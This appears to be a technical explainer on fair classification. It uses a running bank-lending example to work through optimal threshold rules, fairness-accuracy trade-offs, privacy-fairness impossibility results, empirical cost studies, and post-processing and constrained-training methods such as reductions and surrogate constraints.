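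Convexity depends on measuring the disparity as a difference. Menon and Williamson note that their proof does not cover ratios, and the lending example shows that convexity can fail for them. Suppose the bank has accepted all of group B's applicants at 0.40, so that the ratio of the rates is 0.889. Raising the required ratio to 0.944 lowers accuracy by 0.88 percentage points, but raising it by the same amount again, to 1, lowers accuracy by only 0.78. The second step has a smaller effect because, as group A's rate falls, each further cut of the same size raises the ratio by more.

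The constraint does not reduce accuracy when the tolerance is at or above the unconstrained optimum's gap, so the curve is flat there. Menon and Williamson relate the length of this flat range to the features. When the features that predict the label carry little information about group membership, the unconstrained optimum is already close to fair and the constraint has little effect.

### Lotteries at the threshold

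The proof assumed that some t gives a gap of exactly δ. This is true when scores vary continuously, because raising t slightly then changes only a few decisions, but it is not true in the lending example. At a tolerance of 0.20, the required t is 0.125, which puts group B's threshold at 0.40, the score of 250 applicants. Refusing them all leaves the gap at 0.30, and accepting them all reduces it to 0.10. To reach 0.20, the bank has to accept half of them, and it has to choose at random because they all have the same score and group.

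Forbidding the lottery can greatly reduce accuracy. If the bank must treat people with the same group and score alike, group A's true positive rate can only be 0, 0.10, 0.90 or 1, and group B's can only be a multiple of 0.20. These rates are within 0.05 of each other only when both are 0 or both are 1, so the bank must refuse everyone or accept everyone. Either way, its accuracy is 50%. With a lottery, it reaches 71.67% by refusing about 33 of the 600 group A applicants with a score of 0.75.

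Zeng and colleagues treat this case in an appendix. The bank accepts everyone above the threshold, refuses everyone below it, and accepts those exactly on it with a probability that brings the gap to δ. Alabdulmohsin (2020) had also proved, in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, that the best rule in a broad setting consists of group thresholds, possibly with randomization at them. Since the bank starts with the changes that lose the least accuracy per unit of reduction in the gap, it never needs to randomize within more than one combination of group and score.

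When there are finitely many combinations of features, a designer can also find the classifier without the formula, because Menon and Williamson show that the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The program for the lending example has five unknowns, one for the share of applicants to accept in each row of the original table.

With a lottery, the bank makes different decisions about people it cannot tell apart, and some of them will reasonably resent that. Fewer people fall exactly on a threshold when scores are finer, and almost nobody does when the score is continuous.

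### When the bank may not use group membership

With separate thresholds, two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. A lender may be barred from doing this, or may not know an applicant's group when it decides. The theorem has a version for either case, provided the lender has group labels for its past data.

The bank now needs two numbers for each applicant. One is the score r(x), computed without the group. The other, g(x), is the probability that a *qualified* person with features x belongs to group A. In the form that Menon and Williamson derived and that Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms*, restate, the best rule is to accept when

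r(x) × [1 − (λ/π) × (g(x) − k)] > c.

Here π is the share of all applicants who are qualified, and c is one half if the aim is accuracy. To control the difference in true positive rates, k should be group A's share of the qualified. The weight λ corresponds to the price but is on a different scale, and in the lending example it equals 2t.

The rule lowers an applicant's score if qualified people with similar features come disproportionately from group A, and raises it if they come disproportionately from group B, so the effective threshold can differ from one applicant to the next. If the features completely determine the group, g(x) is always 0 or 1 and the rule reduces to the two thresholds of the group-aware case.

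Suppose the bank sees only the score, not the applicant's group. All 250 applicants at 0.40 are from group B, so the bank can still accept them at the same loss as before, 0.125 percentage points of accuracy for each percentage point by which the gap narrows. Down to a tolerance of 0.10, it is as accurate as the group-aware bank. Below that, it has to refuse applicants at 0.75 without knowing their group. Of every ten repayers it refuses, six are from group A and four are from group B, so the gap shrinks by a net two repayers instead of ten. The loss rises to 0.83 points of accuracy per point of gap, five times the group-aware bank's loss. At a tolerance of 0.05 the best accuracy is 68.33%, compared with 71.67% for the group-aware bank, and at zero it is 64.17%, compared with 70.83%. The true positive rate at zero is also lower for both groups, at 0.60 instead of 0.80.

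Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, describe the optimal rule in terms of which unconstrained decisions it reverses. Each person's "bias score" is the effect of a reversal on the gap, divided by the classifier's confidence in its original decision. The best classifier reverses the decisions with the highest scores. In the blind example, the bias score is 8 for people at 0.40 and 1.2 for people at 0.75. These are the reciprocals of 0.125 and 0.83, the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed. Reversing a low-confidence decision loses little accuracy, and Chen and colleagues point to research on university admissions in which narrowing the gender gap typically disadvantaged borderline applicants.

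This rule's blindness to group is debatable, because although the bank never looks at an applicant's group, it estimates something very close to it and adjusts the decision accordingly. Someone from group B whose features are typical of qualified people in group A faces the higher standard, even though the constraint exists to help group B. A lender that objects to group thresholds on principle, and not just because they are illegal, should probably object to this rule too.

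Similar rules hold in more complicated settings. Equalized odds needs two Lagrange multipliers instead of one, because it limits two gaps. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives a correction to the threshold for each person when there are several protected attributes. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a rule for any number of groups and labels that does not use group membership at decision time. They do not assume continuous scores, so their rule also allows random choice among tied labels.

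### Estimating the rule from data

A real bank has to estimate the quantities in these formulas. Menon and Williamson proposed the obvious approach, known as a plug-in estimator. For the blind rule, the bank does the following:

1. It estimates π as the share of past borrowers who repaid.
2. It fits a model of repayment, such as a logistic regression, to estimate r(x).
3. It fits a second model, of group membership among people who repaid, to estimate g(x).
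4. It puts the estimates into the formula and accepts everyone who passes.

The bank changes the tolerance by adjusting λ, so it can trace the whole trade-off curve without retraining either model. If it is allowed to use group membership, it needs only a model of repayment that includes the group as an input, and a separate threshold for each group.

Menon and Williamson left open whether this procedure finds the best classifier as the amount of data grows. Khurana and colleagues proved that it does. For a fixed λ, the estimated classifier's performance on the combined objective of error and fairness converges to the optimum, and both groups' true positive rates converge to those of the optimal classifier.

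The proof needs three assumptions. First, both models' estimates must converge to the true probabilities, on average over the population. Second, no appreciable share of people may sit exactly on the decision boundary. Third, the features must lie in a bounded region where people of every kind are reasonably common. Khurana and colleagues make this third assumption for technical convenience and do not need it if the bank can use group membership. The second assumption fails in the lending example at exactly the values of t that matter. At t = 0.125, a tiny error in the estimated score of the applicants at 0.40 determines whether the bank accepts all 250 of them or none.

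Khurana and colleagues also bound the loss from a finite sample. The bound depends on how much data the two models need and on how many people are near the boundary, where a small error in either estimate can reverse a decision.

These guarantees take λ as given, but a bank with a tolerance of 0.05 does not know which λ will produce it. It has to estimate the gap at each λ from the limited number of qualified people in its data. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty for exact equality when group membership is available. They learn the repayment probabilities from labeled data and then set the group thresholds using unlabeled data, which a lender has much more of because it includes the applicants it refused. They proved that their classifier's unfairness converges to zero and its error converges to the lowest possible under exact equality.

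## Accuracy lost in the worst cases and in real data

In the lending example, closing the gap completely lowers the bank's accuracy by 4.17 percentage points. The resulting classifier is still correct for 71% of applicants, whereas accepting everyone or refusing everyone would be correct for about half. But Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that for some populations, no classifier with exactly equal true positive rates is more accurate than making the same decision for everyone.

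### When a constant answer is the best fair classifier

One of their examples has only four kinds of people. Scaled up to 800 loan applicants in two groups, C and D, it looks like this:

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.75 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| C | 0.45 | 300 | 135 | 165 |
| D | 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| D | 0.75 | 200 | 150 | 50 |

A bank that lends to everyone correctly classifies only the 520 repayers, for an accuracy of 65%. Without a fairness constraint, the bank maximizes accuracy by refusing only the 300 applicants with a 0.45 probability of repaying, and reaches 68.75%. It then accepts all of group D's repayers but only 75 of group C's 210, so the gap between the groups' acceptance rates among repayers is 0.643.

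The bank can close this gap by accepting group C's applicants at 0.45 or by refusing people from group D. According to the formula for the most accurate classifier, accepting lowers accuracy by 0.058 per unit of gap closed, and refusing lowers it by at least 0.258. The bank therefore accepts applicants at 0.45 until the gap is gone, and by then it has accepted everybody. The trade-off curve is a straight line, with each 0.10 of tolerance raising accuracy by about 0.58 percentage points.

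Refusing some people in both groups does not help. If the bank refuses 140 of group C's applicants at 0.45, it makes 14 more correct decisions on average, but group C's true positive rate falls by 0.30. To lower group D's rate by the same amount, the bank has to refuse 124 of group D's applicants at 0.75, and so makes 62 fewer correct decisions on average.

With any tolerance above zero, the bank does slightly better than the constant answer. Its best accuracy is 65.29% at a tolerance of 0.05 and 65.58% at 0.10.

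Pinzón and colleagues show that such populations exist whatever features the bank records, provided the features can take at least two values. In their general construction, everyone in group D has a score above one half, with an average of q. Group C has members both above and below one half, and those below have an average score of s. Let d be group D's share of the population and p the share that is both in group C and qualified. Accepting group C's low scorers then reduces accuracy by (p/s) × (1 − 2s) per unit of gap closed, and refusing people from group D at random reduces it by d × (2q − 1). The construction requires that p be less than d × s, so that p/s is less than d, and that q be at least as far above one half as s is below it. Accepting therefore always loses less accuracy than refusing, and the bank ends up accepting everyone.

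These conditions are stricter than necessary. The 800 applicants don't meet the first one, because group C has 210 repayers and the limit would be 180, but the constant answer is still the best.

The drop to trivial accuracy, the accuracy of a constant answer, is only 3.75 points in this example, less than the loss in the lending example, but it can be much larger. Suppose 1,000 applicants are split evenly between two groups. In one group, the score separates 250 certain repayers from 250 certain defaulters. In the other, everyone has a score of 0.01, so about five of the 500 would repay and the bank cannot tell which. Lending to the 250 certain repayers is 99.5% accurate, with a gap of 1. To equalize the rates, the bank must either lend to all 500 people in the second group, which reduces accuracy to 50.5%, or lend to nobody, which reduces it to 74.5%. Refusing everyone is therefore the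 most accurate fair classifier. A tolerance of 0.10 would let the bank lend to 25 of the 250 repayers, for an accuracy of 77%.

### The part played by uncertain labels

If the features determined the label, every score would be 0 or 1 and the unconstrained optimum would be the perfect predictor, so requiring fairness would not reduce accuracy. The trivial-accuracy theorem therefore depends on some people having the same features but different labels.

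In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the score is almost always right, but the fair classifier is still useless because the second group's few repayers are indistinguishable from its defaulters. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier fair. To estimate that loss, a bank has to know how well its score separates the qualified from the unqualified within each group.

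Pinzón and colleagues also give a simple condition that rules out the worst case. If each group has some members with scores above one half and some below, a classifier with equal true positive rates can be more accurate than either constant answer. Suppose the better constant answer is to accept everyone. The bank can refuse a few people below one half in each group, choosing how many so that both true positive rates fall equally. Each refusal is more likely right than wrong, so accuracy rises. If the better constant answer is to refuse everyone, the bank instead accepts a few people above one half in each group.

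The lending example meets this condition, but the 800 applicants do not, because nobody in group D has a score below one half. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a meaningful gain in accuracy, however. Adding one person with a score of 0.49 to group D would satisfy it, but the best fair classifier would then beat the constant answer by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

### Training on private data

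To close a gap, a bank needs to know which group each past borrower belonged to, and the finished model may reveal this. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a support vector machine, a classifier whose stored form includes some of its training records. If race is one of the features, anyone who has the model can read the race of the people in those records. Cryptographic methods let a bank and a regulator train a model together without showing each other their data, but they don't prevent this leak, because the finished model itself reveals the information.

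Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding randomness to the training. Let M be a training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of classifiers it might produce,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + η.

(Most papers write δ instead of η for the last term, but here δ is the tolerance.) A small ε means nobody can learn much about one person from the classifier. At ε = 0.1, changing one record raises the probability of any outcome by at most 11%, plus η. Privacy is "pure" if η is zero and "approximate" if η is small and positive.

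Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, found that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates, even for an algorithm that knows the whole population. They worked with false negative rates, which are equal exactly when true positive rates are equal. Agarwal (2020), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness, Interpretability, and Privacy in Machine Learning*, extended the result to approximate fairness. A purely differentially private algorithm that always keeps the gap within the tolerance can produce only constant classifiers.

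Agarwal's theorem holds for every population and for any tolerance below 1, while the theorem of Pinzón and colleagues holds only for some populations and for exact equality. Unlike Agarwal's, however, their theorem has no privacy requirement.

The proof in Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* has three steps:

1. If the algorithm can produce a classifier h from one dataset, it can also produce h from any neighboring dataset. Otherwise a positive probability would be at most e^ε times zero. Since a chain of neighbors connects any two datasets, the algorithm can produce h from all of them.
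2. The algorithm always stays within the tolerance, so h must be within the tolerance on every dataset.
3. If h is not constant, it accepts some kind of person from one group and refuses some kind of person from the other. On a population made up of only these two kinds, with repayers among both, the true positive rates are 1 and 0. So h must be constant.

Agarwal wrote the proof partly because the earlier one, by Cummings and colleagues, has a gap. They constructed a population on which a classifier was supposed to have unequal true positive rates, but according to Agarwal both rates are 1. He still believes their statement is correct, and his theorem implies it.

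This argument does not depend on the size of ε. The theorem applies even when ε is 1,000, which protects nobody in practice. The word "always" makes the requirement so severe, because the algorithm must have zero probability of producing an unfair classifier on any data.

### Private algorithms that are approximately fair

Cummings and colleagues also proved that a private algorithm can be accurate and approximately fair with high probability. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) describe the algorithm in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy. It gives each candidate classifier a penalty equal to its error plus its unfairness, then draws one at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the penalty grows. It can still pick a very unfair classifier, but this is extremely unlikely. Scoring every candidate is impractical for most kinds of model, so Cummings and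 colleagues added a faster algorithm with a similar guarantee.

Jagielski and colleagues built two private algorithms for approximate equalized odds. The first adjusts the decisions of a classifier trained without group membership. It counts the people with each combination of decision, group and label, and adds random noise to each count. It then uses the noisy counts to calculate how often to accept people in each group, given the original decision. The noise changes each count by about 2/ε people on average.

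The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − β, where the designer chooses β. With two groups, the gap in true positive rates on the training data exceeds the tolerance by at most

8L/(nε − 4L), where L = ln(8/β)

and n is the number of qualified people in the group that has fewer of them. Suppose the bank has records of 2,000 past borrowers, divided as in the lending example, and sets ε to 1 and β to 0.05. The gap may then exceed the tolerance by up to 0.085, and the error rate may be up to 12 percentage points higher than without the noise. With 200,000 records in the same proportions, these figures fall to 0.0008 and 0.12 points. They are upper limits, and noise of about two people per count will usually do far less damage. But with 20 qualified members in a group, the formula gives no guarantee at all.

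The second algorithm builds fairness into the training, and its classifier does not require an applicant's group as an input. The algorithm trains in rounds, correcting the classifier after each one. Without privacy, more rounds always bring the classifier closer to the best fair one. With privacy, each additional round requires adding more noise to every round, so the designer has to trade accuracy against fairness at a given level of privacy. Jagielski and colleagues could largely avoid this extra trade-off when the classifier could use group membership, though they proved this only for equal false positive rates.

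These algorithms seem to contradict Agarwal's theorem, but they promise something weaker.

| Result | Kind of privacy | Fairness guarantee | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues, impossibility | Pure, for the whole record | Exact equality, always | No better than a constant answer |
| Agarwal | Pure, for the whole record | Gap within the tolerance, always | A constant answer |
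| Jagielski and colleagues, first algorithm | Pure, for group membership only | Gap near the tolerance, with probability 1 − β | Useful classifiers, given enough data |
| Jagielski and colleagues, second algorithm | Approximate, for group membership | Gap near the tolerance, with probability 1 − β | Useful classifiers, given enough data |

The decisive difference is β, which allows the first algorithm of Jagielski and colleagues to fail occasionally, when the noise happens to be large. Agarwal instead explains the contrast by the kind of privacy, noting that Jagielski and colleagues allow η to be positive, but this is true only of their second algorithm. The first is purely private. It protects only group membership, but that does not explain the contrast either. If an algorithm had to be fair with certainty, one could still change people's recorded groups one at a time until all the qualified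 people it accepted were in one group and all those it refused were in the other.

Approximate privacy is a second way to avoid the impossibility results. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) criticizes both results for covering only pure privacy, which is more restrictive and rarely used in practice. When η is positive, the first step of Agarwal's proof fails, because a classifier with a probability of η or less on one dataset may have a probability of zero on a neighboring one. An algorithm could therefore gradually lower a classifier's probability as the data approach a dataset on which that classifier would violate the tolerance. With ε = 1 and η at one in a million, the probability can fall from nearly one to zero over about thirty changed records. The algorithm would never produce an unfair classifier, and on data well inside the tolerance it would almost always produce a useful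 one.

This works only with a tolerance. Under exact equality, changing a single qualified person's record usually makes the rates unequal, so a useful classifier could appear only with probability around η. That fits the report by Ferry and colleagues that the 2019 impossibility result carries over to approximate privacy because η is normally tiny. For a bank that wants privacy, the accuracy recovered directly is only a small part of the benefit of a small positive tolerance.

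In practice, privacy and fairness still conflict. To be fair to a small group, a model has to learn a lot from each member, but privacy limits how much it may learn from any one person. Ferry and colleagues describe experiments on images and text in which a common method of private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. They also describe how fairness constraints made it easier for an attacker to work out whether a particular person had been in the training data, especially if that person belonged to the disadvantaged group.

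### Credit scores in 2003

Measurements on real data give some idea of how much accuracy is usually lost, while the theorems cover the worst cases. Hardt and colleagues calculated what several fairness conditions would cost a lender, using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. The data covered Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

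Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and at that score 82% of people did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed a lender that breaks even at 82%. For such a lender, lending to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. They found the most profitable thresholds under each condition and added lotteries for equalized odds.

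| Condition | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| None, with a separate threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equality of opportunity costs 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. A lender that already used a single threshold would lose about 6.5% of its profit by switching to equality of opportunity. Under that single threshold, among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people.

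Equalized odds costs almost three times as much as equality of opportunity because the scores were more accurate for white people than for the other groups. The lender can still use that accuracy under equality of opportunity, but equalized odds requires it to classify every group as poorly as the group with the least accurate scores. People in all four groups who would repay then find it slightly harder to get a loan.

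The study has no figures for tolerances above zero. But the lowest attainable loss is convex in the tolerance, so a lender allowed half of the original gap would lose at most 3.6% of the maximum profit, half the loss at zero tolerance.

A real lender's loss could be quite different. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account because this made the contrast between the conditions easier to see. The same cutoff of 620 corresponded to a default rate of only about 2% on individual new loans.

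### Public programs

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, substantially reduced disparities between groups in every setting they studied, with almost no loss of accuracy. The settings were programs in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that used a model to decide who should get a limited amount of help. After training the model, they adjusted the selection so that people in need had more similar chances of being selected across groups, without changing the number of places. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who had the need.

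The fixed number of places helps explain this. A program that picks the people with the highest scores has about the same cutoff in both groups, so the people it swaps to narrow the gap have similar scores. Suppose a program has 1,000 places and each of two groups contains 400 people in need. It replaces 50 people from the favored group, whose scores average 0.42, with 50 from the other group, whose scores average 0.40. The gap shrinks by about 0.10, and the program reaches one fewer person in need on average, which lowers its precision by 0.1 percentage points.

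The result may not extend to programs with few people near the cutoff, or to lenders, which can change how many people they accept. It is still good evidence that a smaller gap doesn't always require a large loss of accuracy.

### Estimating the best possible curve

A trained model may lose accuracy because the fairness condition lowers the best attainable accuracy for that population, or because the training method is poor. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, separate these causes by estimating the best attainable accuracy at each tolerance without training a fair classifier. The estimate requires only each person's group and "soft label", the probability that the person's label is positive.

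Without a fairness condition, the best decision about a person with probability r is wrong with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller. The lowest possible error rate is the average of these error probabilities over everyone. In the lending example, the error probability is 0.25 for applicants at 0.75, 0.40 for those at 0.40 and 0.20 for those at 0.20. The average is 0.25, which matches the unconstrained optimum's accuracy of 75%.

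With a fairness condition, the thresholds have to be estimated too, so Sharma and colleagues split the data into two parts. They use the first part to estimate the number of qualified people in each group, by averaging the soft labels, and to calculate the thresholds for a given value of t. They use the second part to estimate the error rate and the gap at those thresholds. They then repeat the second calculation with new thresholds, halving the range of possible values of t each time, until the gap matches the tolerance.

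The search is short because t never has to exceed the larger of the two groups' values of p, where p is the share of the population that is both in the group and qualified. By the time t equals the favored group's p, that group's threshold has risen to 1 and the bank accepts essentially nobody from it.

Sharma and colleagues proved that their estimates converge to the true values as the data grow. The proof assumes that scores vary continuously, so it does not cover the lending example, where hundreds of people share a score. Their error bound for the thresholds also gets much worse when a group's qualified members are a small share of the population, as is often true of the groups that a fairness condition is supposed to protect.

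In experiments on synthetic and real data, the estimated curve generally had a lower error rate at each gap than competing methods achieved, as expected of a limit. The exception was a method that optimizes a different lower bound. The result also held on Adult, a standard dataset of census records used to predict income, where the soft labels were noisy estimates from a logistic regression.

A bank could use such a curve to set a tolerance before building a classifier. It could also compare a finished classifier with the curve, and if the classifier falls well short, a better training method might recover some of the accuracy. The estimate is reliable only if the soft labels are accurate. If a model assigns a 0.90 probability of repayment to people who repay 75% of the time, the calculation gives an error rate of 10% for those people, but no classifier using the same features could get below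 25%.

### Why the losses differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the units. Profit is what remains after losses on bad loans, so a modest change in decisions can remove a large share of it. If the profit-maximizing bank in the lending example closes the gap by refusing 200 more people from group A, its accuracy falls by 5 percentage points and its profit by 20%. The 7.2% in the credit study is therefore not directly comparable with the figures for accuracy or precision.

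The remaining difference depends on the size of the original gap and on how many people have scores near the threshold. When scores vary continuously, the first people whose decisions the bank changes have scores almost exactly at one half, so changing those decisions barely reduces accuracy. Each change loses more accuracy as the bank moves further from the threshold, so closing a gap three times as large loses about nine times as much accuracy.

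Suppose that two groups of equal size each have half their members qualified, and that each 0.01-wide range of scores around one half contains 1% of each group. Closing a gap of 0.10 lowers accuracy by about 0.25 percentage points, and closing a gap of 0.30 lowers it by about 2.25. If only half as many people had scores near the threshold, both losses would double, because the bank would have to move its thresholds twice as far to change the same number of decisions.

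In the lending example, nobody has a score between 0.40 and 0.75, so the bank loses substantial accuracy from the first decision it changes. The example of 1,000 applicants in two very different groups is the extreme case. The gap is as large as it can be and nobody's score is near one half, so the bank can close the gap only by reversing decisions that are almost certainly right.

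## Building a classifier that meets the tolerance

To meet its chosen tolerance, a bank can change the training data, constrain the training, or adjust the trained model's decisions, which is called post-processing. A comparison of 11,000 models contradicts, at least for tabular data, the usual view that constrained training typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats that view, along with the usual view that post-processing is versatile and avoids retraining.

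### Choosing thresholds on the ROC curve

Post-processing needs only a score, a label and a group for each person in a set of past cases. The thresholds the bank could set for one group trace a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each threshold gives one point, with the group's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. A threshold that nobody passes gives the point (0, 0), and one that everybody passes gives (1, 1). The better the score, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where the bank accepts every repayer and no defaulters.

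In the lending example, group A's curve has one corner, at (0.43, 0.90), where the bank accepts the applicants at 0.75. Group B's has two, at (0.15, 0.60) and (0.38, 0.80). Choosing randomly between two thresholds gives a point on the straight line between their corners. With more randomness, the bank can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

For exact equality, the bank only has to choose the true positive rate that both groups will share. Given that rate, it reads the lowest possible false positive rate off each group's curve and calculates the accuracy. In the example, accuracy is 70% at a shared rate of 0.60, 70.83% at 0.80 and 65% at 0.90. Because the regions are convex, accuracy has a single peak, and a ternary search finds it quickly. The bank compares the accuracy at two rates, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats. Hardt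 and colleagues used a search of this kind for exact equalized odds.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, pointed out that popular software packages lacked an efficient method for the approximate condition, and supplied one as a linear program. They wrote it for equalized odds. For true positive rates alone, it has these parts:

- Each group g has two unknowns, its false positive rate F_g and its true positive rate T_g.
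- The program minimizes the error rate, which is the sum over groups of u_g × F_g + p_g × (1 − T_g). Here p_g is the share of all applicants who are qualified and in group g, and u_g is the share who are unqualified and in group g.
- Each point (F_g, T_g) must lie in the region under group g's ROC curve. The region is a polygon, so this amounts to one linear inequality per edge.
- For every pair of groups, |T_a − T_b| ≤ δ.

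In the lending example, the error rate is 0.175F_A + 0.325F_B + 0.25(1 − T_A) + 0.25(1 − T_B). At a tolerance of 0.05, the solution puts group A at (0.40, 0.85) and group B at (0.38, 0.80). Its accuracy is 71.67%, which matches the formula for the most accurate classifier. The bank can use a single threshold for group B because its point is a corner, but group A's point lies on an edge, so the bank needs a lottery among the group A applicants at 0.75.

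When false positive rates are unconstrained, the best point for each group is always on its curve, since moving left from a point below the curve improves accuracy. Equalized odds can force the group with the more accurate score below its curve, and the bank must then randomize some decisions. In an illustration by Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of 0.05 removed the need to randomize.

Zeng and colleagues search for the price t instead, by the same repeated halving that Sharma and colleagues use to estimate the trade-off curve.

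### Training as a game

Group thresholds require the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides. Constrained training can produce a model that works without that information. One of the main methods is the reductions approach, published in 2018 by Alekh Agarwal (not the Agarwal who wrote the privacy theorem), Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues. It turns fair training into a series of ordinary training runs in which some mistakes count more than others.

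Let the gap be group A's true positive rate minus group B's, so that it can be negative. The method sets up a game over the quantity

error + λ₁ × (gap − δ) + λ₂ × (−gap − δ).

A learner tries to make this quantity small by choosing the classifier. An opponent tries to make it large by choosing the penalties λ₁ and λ₂, which cannot be negative and whose sum is capped. If the classifier exceeds the tolerance, the opponent can raise the matching penalty until the violation outweighs any gain in accuracy. If the classifier is within the tolerance, the opponent does best by setting both penalties to zero, so only the error counts. With a high enough cap, the equilibrium is the most accurate classifier that meets the tolerance, up to a small error.

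Each round has two steps:

1. The learner trains on weighted data. Write λ for λ₁ − λ₂. Refusing a repayer counts as 1 − λ/p_A mistakes in group A and 1 + λ/p_B mistakes in group B, while accepting a defaulter counts as one mistake in either group. Any training algorithm that accepts weights will do.
2. The opponent measures the gap and multiplies each penalty by a factor that grows exponentially with the violation. This gives the algorithm its usual name, exponentiated gradient.

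Suppose the bank wants a gap of 0.05 in the lending example. As with a fixed penalty, the gap falls to 0.10 when λ passes 0.125. This is still too large, so λ rises past 0.167. The learner then refuses all 600 of group A's applicants at 0.75, and the gap becomes −0.80. The penalty then falls, and the cycle repeats.

Because no single round produces a gap of 0.05, the method chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. In the long run, about 17 of every 18 have a gap of 0.10 and the other has a gap of −0.80. This gives an average gap of 0.05 and an accuracy of 71.67%, again the best possible. However, a group A applicant with a score of 0.75 has a 1 in 18 chance of getting a classifier that rejects everyone in group A, which the bank may find hard to explain. A simpler version tries a grid of values for λ and keeps the best single model. Fairlearn implements both versions.

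The opponent measures the gap on the training data, which can be unreliable for flexible models. A model that has memorized its training labels accepts every repayer in that data, so both rates are 1 and the gap is zero, even if the gap is large for new applicants. For this reason, *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, recommends enforcing the condition on separate validation data.

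### Stand-ins that hide the gap

Michele Donini, Luca Oneto and colleagues proposed a more direct approach in 2018. They minimize the usual training loss subject to a limit on the gap. This is difficult because the gap depends on how many repayers pass the threshold. That number changes only when someone crosses the threshold, so making small changes to the model usually doesn't reveal how to reduce the gap. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the corresponding problem for equalized odds is computationally hard.

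Donini and colleagues therefore replace the count with an average. Let f(x) be the model's raw output, with the bank accepting anyone for whom f(x) is positive. Their constraint is

|average f(x) among group A's repayers − average f(x) among group B's repayers| ≤ δ.

For a linear model, this constraint is convex, so standard software finds the best solution. At δ = 0, the model's score cannot change along the direction in feature space from group A's average repayer to group B's.

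In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) showed that a classifier can satisfy such a constraint perfectly and still be very unfair. In the lending example, suppose a model gives a raw output of 1 to everyone at 0.75, −9 to group A's applicants at 0.20, and −1.5 to group B's applicants at 0.40 and 0.20. Group A has 450 repayers at 1 and 50 at −9, and group B has 300 at 1 and 200 at −1.5, so the average output for repayers is zero in both groups. The constraint therefore holds even at δ = 0, but the true positive rates are 0.90 for group A and 0.60 for group B.

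Adding a constant to every output changes who gets a loan, but it moves both averages equally, so their difference stays at zero. If the bank adds 2, it accepts all of group B and the gap becomes 0.10 in B's favor. If it subtracts 2, it refuses everyone and the gap disappears. Lohaus and colleagues proved that such a shift never changes the value of the linear constraint.

A more complex model makes this worse, because it can move a few people's outputs a long way without changing any decisions. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible models on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, using the demographic parity version of the constraint. Changing the tolerance had no effect on the true gap unless they also penalized complexity heavily. A theorem by Donini and colleagues bounds the difference between the stand-in and the true gap, but only if the raw outputs are close enough to 1 and −1 on average.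 They check this condition after training, when the bank could measure the true gap directly.

Other stand-ins have different problems. One method from 2019 bounds the gap from above with a convex function and from below with a concave one. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier satisfied both bounds unless the permitted gap was above 1.13, even though the gap can never exceed 1.

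Their own method, SearchFair, uses a convex stand-in for the gap only to guide training. It adds λ times the stand-in to the training loss, measures the true gap of the resulting model, and adjusts λ by binary search until the true gap is close to zero. This works because, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ. The lending example violates one of these conditions, that almost nobody sits exactly on the threshold. The tests aimed for a gap of zero, but the same search could stop at any tolerance between zero and the original gap.

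Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with five alternatives on six datasets, for both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. Its gaps were always very close to zero, sometimes with a small increase in error. Only one alternative matched it, a method that directly handles the non-convex problem. The linear stand-ins often did reasonably well with simple models but badly with flexible ones. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they barely helped with either kind of model.

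### Closer approximations

In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) give up convexity to get a better approximation. They pass each raw output through a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold, then average the results. An output of −9 then counts about as much as any other clear refusal, so extreme values can no longer cancel out acceptances.

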